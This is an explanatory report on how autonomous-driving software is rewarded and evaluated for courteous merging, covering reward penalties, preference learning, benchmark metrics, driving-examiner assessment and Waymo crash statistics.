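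The declines are small, and NoRD improved on every measure, possibly because it started lower. Optimising an incomplete score therefore does not always worsen the behaviour it leaves out. The problem was more blatant in Sisask and colleagues' simulation, where cars drove around stop lines to avoid a penalty.

Zhu and colleagues found a larger problem when they changed how the simulator carried out the models' plans. When a controller turned the plans into realistic vehicle movements, one model, Qwen-Drive, left the road in 66 of 288 difficult scenes before reinforcement learning and 27 afterwards. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the model left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 afterwards. Most of the trained model's plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the last. The researchers have not isolated the cause, but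 the controller may have been smoothing out faults, so that the score never penalised them.

Designers can add a missing term once they notice it. A newer version of the benchmark scores direction, and one planning method drove in the correct direction slightly more often when it used that version as its target. But the original score also has no term for inconvenience to other drivers, so training on it doesn't penalize a model for making a driver in the main lane brake.

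### Why huge penalties make a timid car

A crash penalty much larger than 100 points can keep software from learning to drive, because software usually begins by driving badly. With a penalty of 8 million points, software that crashes every kilometre scores far better by standing still, and once it learns to do that, it gets no more practice. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several reward designs, reports that policies with a collision penalty and no reward for progress tend to stay put. Another design, which rewarded smoothness, gave a comfortable ride, but the driving was often overly conservative because large safety penalties dominated.

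Even a car that drives well can be too cautious under such a penalty. Suppose merging ahead instead of waiting lets it travel 80 metres farther before the simulation ends, which earns 0.8 points. Merging is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash, so the car will wait if its software overestimates that risk by one in a million.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives well, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. Both methods would help early in training, but they wouldn't help a trained car distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in a million.

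### Why consideration is harder to score

The penalty for inconveniencing others is tiny compared with the penalty for a crash. If making another driver brake gently is penalised 0.1 points and a crash 8 million, one crash counts as much as 80 million of these events. One crash more or less during training then changes the total so much that the software gets hardly any usable signal about whether its driving is becoming more considerate. Leaving out the penalty for inconvenience is also a judgement, because it gives inconvenience a weight of zero.

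The right penalty also depends on the situation. Making another driver slow down is normal when merging into a dense lane, but rude when the car could use the next gap without slowing anyone. A fixed penalty for slowing others would discourage both, and a car could avoid it by never merging. Local customs matter too. Knox and colleagues suggest that an ideal design might need different reward functions for different regions, or a single one that takes the region into account.

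A company cannot easily learn how its vehicle's driving affects people in other vehicles. It can ask its passengers how the ride was, although Knox and colleagues warn that such surveys are biased and disruptive, but it cannot ask a driver the vehicle merged in front of. The vehicle's sensors can measure how hard that driver braked, but not whether they felt bullied or had meant to make room. Social value orientation and courtesy terms reduce the problem to one weight on the other driver's outcome, but the software must still estimate that outcome.

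### Inferring the reward from drivers

In inverse reinforcement learning, designers choose the features that might matter, such as speed, gaps and other drivers' braking, and the software infers their weights from recordings of driving.

Inferring a reward function from recorded driving is difficult because many reward functions explain the same driving. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any recording. Doubling every weight doesn't change any decision. Ambiguity about drivers' motives is more serious. If drivers in the main lane usually slow down when a car merges, they may care about the merging driver's delay, or they may only want a safe gap in front of their own car. A car that learned to reduce other drivers' delays would also leave a space in a stationary queue for someone waiting in a side road, but a car that learned only to keep a safe gap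 would not, because letting that person out doesn't make it any safer.

Researchers often narrow the possible reward functions by assuming that drivers choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e^reward. Under this assumption, if 80% of drivers ease off and 20% do not, the reward for easing off is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. But the same percentages would appear if 80% of drivers always eased off and the rest never did, in which case the inferred reward would not describe any of the drivers.

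More varied recordings of driving can rule out some explanations of the drivers' behaviour. Knox and colleagues still see no apparent way to confirm that a learned reward is correct without already knowing the correct one, but their checks can expose bad rewards. The value judgement lies in choosing the features and the drivers, and in assuming that those drivers did what they thought best.

### Putting safety outside the score

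Designers can also remove safety from the sum, as Schwarting and colleagues did, and use the score only to rank plans that stay within a fixed safety limit, such as an RSS distance. The score then no longer needs a crash penalty of 8 million, so small terms can affect the choice of plan again. Designers instead decide how much risk is acceptable when they set the limit.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, use this structure and add a learned model of how other drivers react:

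1. A neural network, trained on recordings from US Highway 101, predicts how six surrounding vehicles will respond to the car's planned movements.
2. The planner treats these responses as a constraint, much like the laws of motion.
3. It also requires a minimum distance from each vehicle, either lengthwise or sideways.
4. Among the plans that satisfy these limits, it picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost has six terms, which cover the car's target position, speed and lane and the smoothness of its acceleration, heading and steering. The researchers set the weights by hand.
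5. The car carries out the first step of the plan, and the software plans again.

The planner was tested in simulated traffic, where the car had to change lanes three times to reach an exit. The table gives averages over six traffic conditions, with 100 runs in each.

| Planner | Reached the exit | Missed the exit | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 39.3% | 43.0% | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
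| MPCFormer | 94.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

The results support combining learned predictions with fixed limits, although the other vehicles followed a simulator's model of driving and the reinforcement-learning planner kept the reward and settings from its original paper. The limits did not prevent every collision, presumably because they apply to the planner's predictions of where other vehicles will be, which can be wrong.

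The design is "socially aware" only in that it predicts what others will do. All six terms in its cost function concern the car itself. If it predicts that a driver will brake to let it in, it can move in without counting that driver's delay. Sun and colleagues proposed courtesy in response to this behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe their planner as more competitive. They measured the car's success, speed and safety, but not how much it delayed others.

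Lyu and colleagues do include other people in the objective, but only in some situations. They add a layer to a controller that already avoids collisions:

1. For each nearby vehicle, the layer calculates a risk that rises as the two get closer or approach each other faster.
2. It adds up the risks to the car and counts heavier vehicles as more dangerous. A loaded lorry of 40 tonnes and an SUV of two get weights that differ by a factor of 20.
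3. If the total jumps by more than a set amount, the layer works out whose movement contributed more.
4. If it was the other vehicle's, the layer adds two terms to the car's objective, the risk it poses to others and the risk they pose to it. The first counts for more.

The pairwise risk is −ḣ − γh − c, where h is the squared distance between the vehicles minus the squared safe distance, ḣ is the rate at which h changes, γ reflects how aggressively the vehicles behave, and c is a constant. If γ is 1 and the gap between two cars shrinks from 40 metres to 20 at 5 m/s, the risk rises by 1,000.

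The two added terms come from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put avoiding harm to people ahead of a robot's own survival. In one simulation, a car accelerates towards the back of an autonomous lorry. The original controller makes the lorry speed up to keep its distance, while the new layer makes it change lanes and let the car pass. In two others, an autonomous car has one vehicle speeding up behind it and another in the next lane. It changes lanes if a lorry is behind it and a car is in the next lane, but stays in its lane if the two are swapped.

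These are three illustrations, and nobody rated whether the behaviour was what people would expect. The formulas also contain debatable choices. The risk a car poses to others depends on its own mass but not on theirs, so a motorcyclist counts the same as a lorry driver in the same position. Britain's draft principles, however, call for extra consideration for the motorcyclist. The layer also does not act when the autonomous car causes the jump in risk. Lyu and colleagues intend this because they regard a lane change to reach an exit as necessary. But a car merging from a ramp would usually cause the jump, so the layer would have no effect on how considerately it merged.

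### Asking people which plan is better

People can often say which of two merges they prefer even when they cannot put a numerical penalty on forcing another driver to brake. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many scenes require choosing the most appropriate of several feasible paths, and that comparisons are easier to collect than other kinds of supervision.

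To learn from comparisons, the software proposes several plans for a scene and people choose between them. A common model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward of each plan. If three-quarters of raters prefer a gentle merge to an abrupt one, the gentle merge must be worth ln 3, or about 1.1 points, more. Reinforcement learning can then use the inferred rewards. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips them and adjusts the policy to make preferred plans more likely and rejected ones less likely.

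Waymo released *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, chosen because they show rare situations. Raters judged alternative paths for some of the segments, and a "rater feedback score" measures how closely a model's plan matches the paths they preferred.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on this score at the carmaker Li Auto. They found that models trained to copy one recorded path per scene kept producing slight variations of it. Even the best of 128 paths scored below the human driver's, which averaged 8.13. So they trained their model to produce plans for eight intentions, such as accelerating, slowing down or changing lanes. The best of 128 plans then scored 9.14. Raters evidently often preferred a different path from the one the human driver took.

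The model still had to learn which proposal to choose. For each scene, Lu and colleagues generated two plans per intention and rewarded those that scored above the average of all 16. They trained the model on 338 sequences and tested it on 100 others, where its score rose by 0.51, from 7.70 to 8.21. Four other models trained on the same data gained between 0.04 and 0.32. The 0.51 gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 100 sequences to choose the best version of each model. The model's score rose by 1.26 over all 438 sequences, including the training ones, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new scenes.

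They also fixed two flaws in the standard score before using it for training. The score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so a car on the ramp could hesitate and lurch in between and still score well. They checked the plan every second instead. The score also gives credit for matching whichever of up to three rated paths fits best, which could lead a model to learn the easiest one. They instead averaged over the rated paths, with more weight on those that raters liked.

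Other developers construct comparisons automatically. *DriveDPO* (2025) finds plans that are close to the human driver's path but score badly on safety, and trains the policy to reject them. This targets one weakness of imitation, though a formula rather than a person judges safety. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewards closeness to recorded driving in a chosen style, which is closer to imitation than its title suggests.

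When training uses real people's comparisons, the raters and whoever chooses them make the value judgement. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, tested in simulation, that repeatedly asks a passenger which driving style they prefer. A passenger in a hurry may prefer a merge that makes another driver brake. Independent raters have less of a stake in the result, but they aren't the driver who has to brake either. Developers could ask people to judge the same merge from that driver's position, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each point of view.

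### Letting a language model judge

Human ratings are expensive, so some developers instead use AI models that can interpret images and text. In *VL-DPO* (2026), such a model reasons step by step about a scene and ranks the possible paths. This yields up to 11 comparisons per scene, whereas human raters had supplied three.

Training on the AI model's rankings alone improved the rater feedback score, but less than imitating the path that people rated highest. Imitating that path scored about 7.85. Adding human comparisons raised the score to about 8.0, and adding the AI model's comparisons instead raised it further. The paper attributes this to more varied and informative examples of what not to do. That may be so, but the AI model supplied 11 comparisons and people supplied three, so the result does not show that any single comparison by the AI model is better than a person's. The method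 still relied on people to identify the best path and provide the final score.

An AI judge can also replace a formula. *DriveReward* (2026) trains one to predict the benchmark score that Zhu and colleagues examined, then uses its predictions as the reward. Driving models trained this way still don't match those trained on the formula itself. A judge that learns to reproduce a formula will also tend to reproduce its omissions, such as the lack of a term for driving in the right direction. *DriveReward* therefore also tests combining the formula with two of the judge's other ratings.

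If the judge's written reasoning supports a merge because "the other driver slowed down to yield", engineers can check whether the driver did slow down, and why, but the stated reason may not be what determined the ranking. The value judgement now depends partly on the instructions and partly on what the model learned about driving from its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. To rank merges in New Zealand, for example, the model would need to have learned that drivers there take turns, and good scores on Waymo's recordings would not show whether it had.

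## Whether socially compliant driving can be measured

A driving model can score well in training and still merge in a way that annoys the drivers around it, so detecting this requires a different measure. Researchers mostly use near misses, the burden on other drivers, similarity to recorded driving, composite benchmark scores and human judgement. The same merge can score very differently on these measures.

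### Near misses

Crashes are too rare to compare two ways of merging by counting crashes. Surrogate safety measures record how close road users came to hitting each other, as a proxy for crash risk. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it.

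Suppose an autonomous car merges at 18 m/s, 12 metres ahead of a human driver who is doing 20 m/s.

time to collision = 12 / (20 − 18) = 6 seconds

post-encroachment time = 12 / 20 = 0.6 seconds

A long time to collision does not rule out very close following. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s is 12 metres behind an autonomous car travelling at 18 m/s. The time to collision is six seconds, and the CCDM, the model driver in UN Regulation 157, would not brake until it fell below two. But the driver is only 0.6 seconds behind the autonomous car, which is very close at that speed. If both cars were travelling at 20 m/s, the time to collision would be infinite because the gap would not be closing, yet the driver would still be only 12 metres behind.

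Under both measures, the car also gets credit for other people's efforts. Suppose the human driver notices the car on the ramp, brakes to 16 m/s and lets the gap grow to 24 metres before it merges. The post-encroachment time rises to 1.5 seconds, and the time to collision is infinite because the car is now pulling away. The merge looks much safer, but only because the human driver braked. If the car instead stops at the end of the ramp and waits, there may be no near miss to record, no matter how many vehicles are queuing behind it.

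### Burden on others

A more direct approach is to measure how hard the other driver had to brake and how much time they lost. In the example, suppose the driver brakes from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² for two seconds, stays at 16 m/s for three, and takes another four to get back to 20 m/s. Over those nine seconds they cover 24 metres less than they would have at a steady 20 m/s, which is a delay of 1.2 seconds.

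How much an autonomous car slows another driver comes close to what people mean by courtesy, but measuring it requires knowing what that driver would have done without the car. If traffic ahead was about to slow down anyway, the car's merge slowed them very little. A simulator can run the scene again without the car, but nobody can do that on a real road.

As with social value orientation, the result depends on whose delay counts. If the first driver and ten drivers behind each lose 1.2 seconds, the total delay is 13.2 seconds. If the measure covers only the main lane, a car that never leaves the ramp causes no measured delay. There is also no agreed limit on delay. The proposed UN guidance accepts merges that make others adapt their speed, but gives no figure.

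### Likeness to recorded driving

Displacement error is the distance between where a model plans to be and where the recorded driver was, usually averaged over several moments. It is easy to calculate, but a model can score worse for driving more politely than the recorded driver did.

Suppose the recorded driver started on the ramp level with a car in the main lane, both at 20 m/s, and accelerated gently, at 0.5 m/s², to merge ahead. A polite plan slows at the same rate to merge behind, while a careless plan holds 20 m/s and stays alongside the other car as the ramp runs out.

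| Plan | Error after 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s | Average of the five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite: slow down, merge behind | 0.5 m | 4.5 m | 12.5 m | 5.5 m |
| Careless: stay alongside | 0.25 m | 2.25 m | 6.25 m | 2.75 m |

*WOD-E2E* criticizes displacement error because it compares a plan with a single recorded future when several would have been reasonable. If the recorded car followed one of two sensible plans, a polite plan that matches the other has twice the error of a careless plan halfway between them. *WOD-E2E* also cites studies of nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, in which simply extending the car's past movement did well without using any camera images.

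Some benchmarks let a model make several predictions and count only the one closest to what happened. This helps, but the model with the lowest error isn't necessarily the most realistic. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winning entry in Waymo's first contest for simulated traffic, notes that the entry with the lowest error of this kind scored worse for realism than others.

That contest measures likeness differently. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali et al., 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds, by default 32 times (*UniMM*, 2025). The score is an estimate, based on these simulations, of how likely the recorded behaviour was. If the recorded car was doing 18 m/s at some moment and eight of the 32 simulated cars were close to that speed,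 the likelihood is about 0.25.

The score covers nine features, which *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.
- **Map:** leaving the road and distance to its edge.

A weighted average combines the scores for nine features into a number from 0 to 1, with collisions weighted more heavily. When merging from a ramp, a model that sometimes goes ahead of the other car and sometimes behind it gets some credit whichever the recorded driver did. But a model that always waited would still lose marks whenever the recorded driver had gone first, and none of the nine features shows which driver made the other brake.

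Fairly crude models can also score well. SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves vehicles by formula, reached 0.653 on the 2024 version. Among the policies that Cornelisse and colleagues compared in 2026, pure self-play scored lowest, at 0.68, and the imitation model scored highest, at 0.755. Pure self-play fell short mainly on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. But the imitation model collided more and completed fewer of its drives than a policy trained by self-play with a little human data. That may be acceptable for a simulated driver meant to behave like ordinary people, but it isn't for an autonomous car.

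### Composite scores

Other benchmarks combine several checks on the car's own driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) contrasts the realism score with nuPlan, a planning benchmark that mostly checks whether a car stays within set limits. The nuPlan score for a simulated drive is:

(no at-fault collision × stays on the road × right direction × makes progress) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

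NAVSIM, which uses a filtered version of nuPlan's data, has a shorter formula. Zhu and colleagues found that this formula does not account for driving in the wrong direction. The models they examined in 2026 scored up to 0.905.

Suppose a car merges behind the human driver without inconveniencing anyone, but makes only 60% of the possible progress. If it passes every other check, it scores 0.875 under nuPlan's formula and 0.83 under NAVSIM's. A car that merges 12 metres ahead of the driver at the same speed, without speeding or braking hard, can get full marks under both. Neither formula includes the other driver's braking or delay.

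NAVSIM's simulated traffic doesn't react to the car being tested. If a driver in the recording made room for someone, the gap opens at the same moment in the simulation, even if the tested car has given no sign that it will move into it. *WOD-E2E* adds that NAVSIM's score needs labelled positions and future paths for everything the car might hit, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. The score also penalises a car heavily for leaving the road, even when driving partly onto the verge would be the sensible way to avoid a crash.

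### Asking people

In a Turing-style test, people watch a car or ride in it and guess whether a person or software is driving. The car passes if they do no better than chance. A car can easily pass a small test even if people can recognise it, because 100 random guesses will usually produce 40 to 60 right answers. The result also depends on where the judges are. A merge may look human in a video taken from above, while a passenger notices the car hesitating on the ramp.

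Even a reliable pass in a comparison with human drivers would show only that the car drives like them, including any who tailgate. A car could also fail because it made its intentions clearer than most people do.

The rater feedback score in *WOD-E2E* avoids this by relying on human judgments of good driving. For a critical moment, expert raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one must get more than 6. A model's plan then earns credit according to the rated path it matches. If raters gave 9 to merging behind, 7 to merging ahead and 2 to staying alongside, the polite plan would earn about 9, even though its displacement error was twice that of the careless one.

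The final score averages results from 11 kinds of scene, such as cut-ins and construction zones. In October 2026, Seo and Joa reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* a new best of 8.135 on the hidden test scenes, ahead of 8.079 for the next published system. The human drivers' own paths averaged 8.13, about the same as the best software, but on a different set of scenes, used by Lu, Huang and colleagues. The ten published systems that Seo and Joa list for comparison all score between 7.84 and 8.08, and gaps that small may not correspond to any difference other drivers would notice.

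The score is also a poor test of everyday courtesy, because Waymo deliberately left everyday driving out of the dataset. Its automatic filter kept 6,888 of about 6.4 million miles, and human reviewers then discarded most of those, leaving events that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Some take place at freeway entrances and exits, but the raters judge only five seconds of driving, half the time the merge on the ramp takes.

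### Drivers who learned from people

Montali and colleagues want simulated road users that can respond to anything an autonomous car does. If the responses were realistic, a developer could test a merge thousands of times and measure how much the other drivers braked. But simulated drivers mostly learn from recordings of people reacting to other people, and people may react differently to an autonomous car.

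There is some evidence that people drive differently around autonomous vehicles. In a driving-simulator experiment with 62 drivers, people were less willing to yield to autonomous vehicles than to human drivers. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023) found signs that people also change how they drive generally when the traffic around them changes, for example by accelerating faster at traffic lights. It calls for models of human drivers that include this "social contagion". Traffic simulations usually model human drivers the same way however many autonomous vehicles they add. *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2025), a TU Delft dissertation, uses simulator experiments and field tests to study how autonomous vehicles affect how people follow, overtake and accept gaps.

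Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers make room for 70% of human drivers merging from a ramp but only 50% of autonomous cars. A simulated driver trained on recordings of human merges would make room 70% of the time, so an autonomous car developed in that simulator would get 700 gaps in 1,000 simulated merges but only 500 in 1,000 real ones. The realism score would miss this error because it compares simulated drivers with the same kind of recording. A simulated driver that correctly made room less often for autonomous cars would get a lower score.

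The problem is less severe for companies that already have autonomous cars on the road. Waymo collected the *WOD-E2E* segments during both autonomous and manual driving, so some show how people behave around its autonomous vehicles. But these recordings only show how people reacted to the way those vehicles drove at the time, and people might react differently to a new version that merges more firmly.

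### Whether a good score means good driving

Seo and Joa's results allow a partial check on displacement error. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning about a scene before planning a path, and varied how strongly the reasoning influenced the plan. They compared the plans with recorded drives in 358 scenes. They also let the model drive for ten seconds in each of 300 simulated scenes, where its actions affected what happened next. The model passed a scene if it neither left the road nor caused a collision.

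| Influence of the written reasoning | Displacement cost compared with normal | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% lower | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 10.3% lower | 254 | 10 |
| Normal | – | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 16.5% lower | 262 | 7 |

Displacement cost correctly ranked the best version first. But it also ranked the model without reasoning above the normal one, even though the model without reasoning passed fewer scenes and caused eight more collisions. Each version drove each scene only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. On a separate set of Waymo scenes, normal influence had a slightly higher rater feedback score than half influence (8.24 to 8.21), while displacement cost ranked them in the opposite order.

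These scores are related, but not closely enough to substitute for one another. The check was also run entirely on a computer, and a car could pass all 300 scenes while making other drivers brake in every one. Few studies go further. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on cooperating vehicles and found that evaluation still relies mostly on simulation, selected benchmarks and offline tests.

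### What official tests can miss

*Social driving behavior in automated driving*, a report by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, examines how current regulations and test methods deal with behaviour such as yielding and anticipating other people's moves. According to eDriving's *New study highlights a gap in current automated driving system regulations* (2025), SWOV found that regulators neither require automated systems to drive socially nor test whether they do. SWOV judged simulation, road trials and the monitoring of vehicles in service all poorly suited to finding social failings, partly because of narrow test conditions and reliance on reports after the event.

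Simulation, road trials and monitoring in service could each miss a problem with how a car merges from the ramp. In a simulation, the driver in the main lane makes room because of how a programmer wrote the model or what data it was built from. A road trial may include few merges in dense traffic, and nobody interviews the drivers the car held up. Monitoring in service depends on what companies have to report. Britain's pilot scheme, which allows vehicles on the road without a safety driver, will require reports of events such as collisions and traffic infractions, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Making another driver brake gently on every journey is neither a collision nor an infraction, so it might go unreported.

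SWOV wants clearer definitions, driving simulators with better models of human behaviour, and checks for social problems before vehicles go into service. Its reasons concern how the tests work, so they make it plausible that the tests miss some failings, but they don't show how many.

### Sending in the examiner

Britain is trying a different remedy. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted behavioural competencies from the driving examiners' framework. According to *Automated vehicles*, the agencies will use them first for the pilot scheme and expect them to help with full authorisation later. In the pilots, the competencies only support the main assessment, which consists of an audit of the company's processes, a review of its safety case, and spot tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

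DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, which covers driving tests for humans, already describes several ways a merge can go wrong. A candidate fails for a single serious or dangerous fault, or for 16 ordinary driving faults. The table applies some of the guide's examples to the ramp.

| What the driver does | Fault in the guide |
|---|---|
| Looks properly but misjudges the gap, so an approaching driver slows down safely | Driving fault |
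| Pulls out without looking effectively | Serious fault |
| Fails to go when it is safe and correct to do so | Driving fault |
| Stops and waits when it is safe and reasonable to proceed | Serious fault |

The guide partly fills the gap that SWOV describes. It lets an examiner mark both the burden on others and needless hesitation without waiting for a crash. A candidate can also fail for repeating a driving fault that would be forgiven once. A car that made someone slow down at every merge could therefore fail even if no single merge was dangerous.

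The guide leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement. To decide whether a small error deserves a mark, examiners imagine it is the candidate's sixteenth and ask whether they could justify a fail. DVSA says assessment is a practical skill, and in a 2026 job advertisement, *Connected and Automated Mobility Services (CAMS) Automated Vehicle Driving Standards Specialist*, it asked for assessors who already hold an examiner's warrant.

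A test drive is a small sample. If a car hesitates badly at one merge in 100, an examiner who watches five merges has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The examiner would need to watch about 300 merges to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. This matters less with a learner driver, because someone who handles five merges well can probably handle the sixth. Software may handle thousands and then fail at one because of, say, an unusual shadow across the lane marking.

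### One number or a judgement

Some engineers think judgement of this kind is too vague to design for. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, argues in *Safe AV-human interaction* that industry and regulators need to turn subjective guidelines into objective engineering requirements. It proposes to write social expectations as mathematical statements. On the ramp, for instance, one statement might limit how hard the car makes a driver in the main lane brake. TNO would rank the statements by importance, find the range of values that competent human drivers produce for each, and combine them into a single criterion, which would also show where a human or artificial driver needs to improve.

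A developer could run such a test on every merge its cars make, which would solve the examiner's sampling problem, and two laboratories with the same data would get the same answer. But they could agree on a wrong answer, so supporters of a single number need to show that people on the road find better-scoring merges more considerate, and that this remains true once companies train their cars to raise the score. Zhu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that. TNO's approach also requires someone to choose the competent drivers, as imitation of good drivers does.

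Supporters of using examiners have to show that two examiners would reach the same verdict. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of this when faults are rare. Suppose two examiners watch the same 100 merges, each marks ten as faulty, and they agree about 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 if each chose their ten faults at random, and they agree on only five of the 15 merges that either of them faulted. DVSA trains and supervises its examiners to keep their marking uniform, which should help, but their experience is with human candidates. A pause that suggests nerves in a learner could mean something different in an autonomous vehicle.

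Researchers could test both methods by asking drivers in the main lane to rate real merges in front of them, then comparing those ratings with the scores and the examiners' marks. The drivers would not be told which cars were autonomous, but this would be hard to hide because many autonomous cars carry visible sensors. Drivers who recognised one might rate it lower because it was autonomous, or forgive a hesitation they would have resented from a human driver.

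## Whether fitting in makes driving safer, and when to yield, insist or break a rule

Crashes are easier to count than courtesy, and some people think crash counts are what matter when judging autonomous vehicles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a favourable study of Waymo's crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) responded that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

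The opposing argument is that a car that surprises people passes risk and delay on to them. If the autonomous car on the ramp brakes for no visible reason, the driver behind it may stop in time but be hit by the next car. That crash would not count against the autonomous car's own record, because nothing touched it.

### The crash record

Researchers know most about Waymo, because it publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Its study of the first 56.7 million such miles, to January 2025, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The British government quotes this figure in *Automated vehicles*. A study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

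These were liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment from Waymo's side. A driver who rear-ends a Waymo car usually pays for the crash, so the claims provide little information about crashes that a surprising manoeuvre by the Waymo car helped to cause.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, including the earlier miles. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, but the reduction varied by crash type.

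| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. If driving more predictably would prevent further injuries, many of those injuries are probably from front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's totals don't separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit.

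The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

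Other companies' cars may be less safe than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in the early San Francisco services, Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while those of Cruise, which General Motors owned, crashed significantly more often. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

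### How roads and reporting rules affect the comparison

None of these comparisons includes merging onto a freeway. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and Waymo's latest comparison covers only surface streets because its freeway mileage is still small.

Even on city streets, people and robotaxis drive in different places. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo crashes they counted happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. They could not correct for this difference because they had no mileage data by speed limit.

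The choice of human comparison group can also matter a lot. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo weights its figure towards the places where its cars drive most and adjusts it upward for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars have 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the first comparison and 90% fewer in the second, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

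Reporting rules, by contrast, make autonomous cars' crash rates look higher relative to human drivers'. Until June 2025, American companies had to report almost any physical contact involving an autonomous car. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and about half of all crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police.

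Counting tows can overstate how serious autonomous cars' crashes are, because companies also tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every American operator. In 791 crashes only the autonomous car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for autonomous cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

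Robotaxis also drive empty, so about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody on board to injure. Jang estimates that this explains 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury. It can't explain the 82% drop in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### Who hits whom

Teoh and colleagues' crash rates per mile are more useful than the share of robotaxi crashes in which a human driver rear-ended the robotaxi. Critics often point out that most robotaxi crashes are of this kind, but the share will rise if the car avoids other kinds of crash.

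| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | about 22 | 91% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | about 22 | 40% lower |

The 40% reduction could be due to chance, because the statistical range runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Still, the figures give no sign that people run into Waymo's cars more often than into each other's. They don't show whether the reduction would have been larger if the cars had been easier to anticipate.

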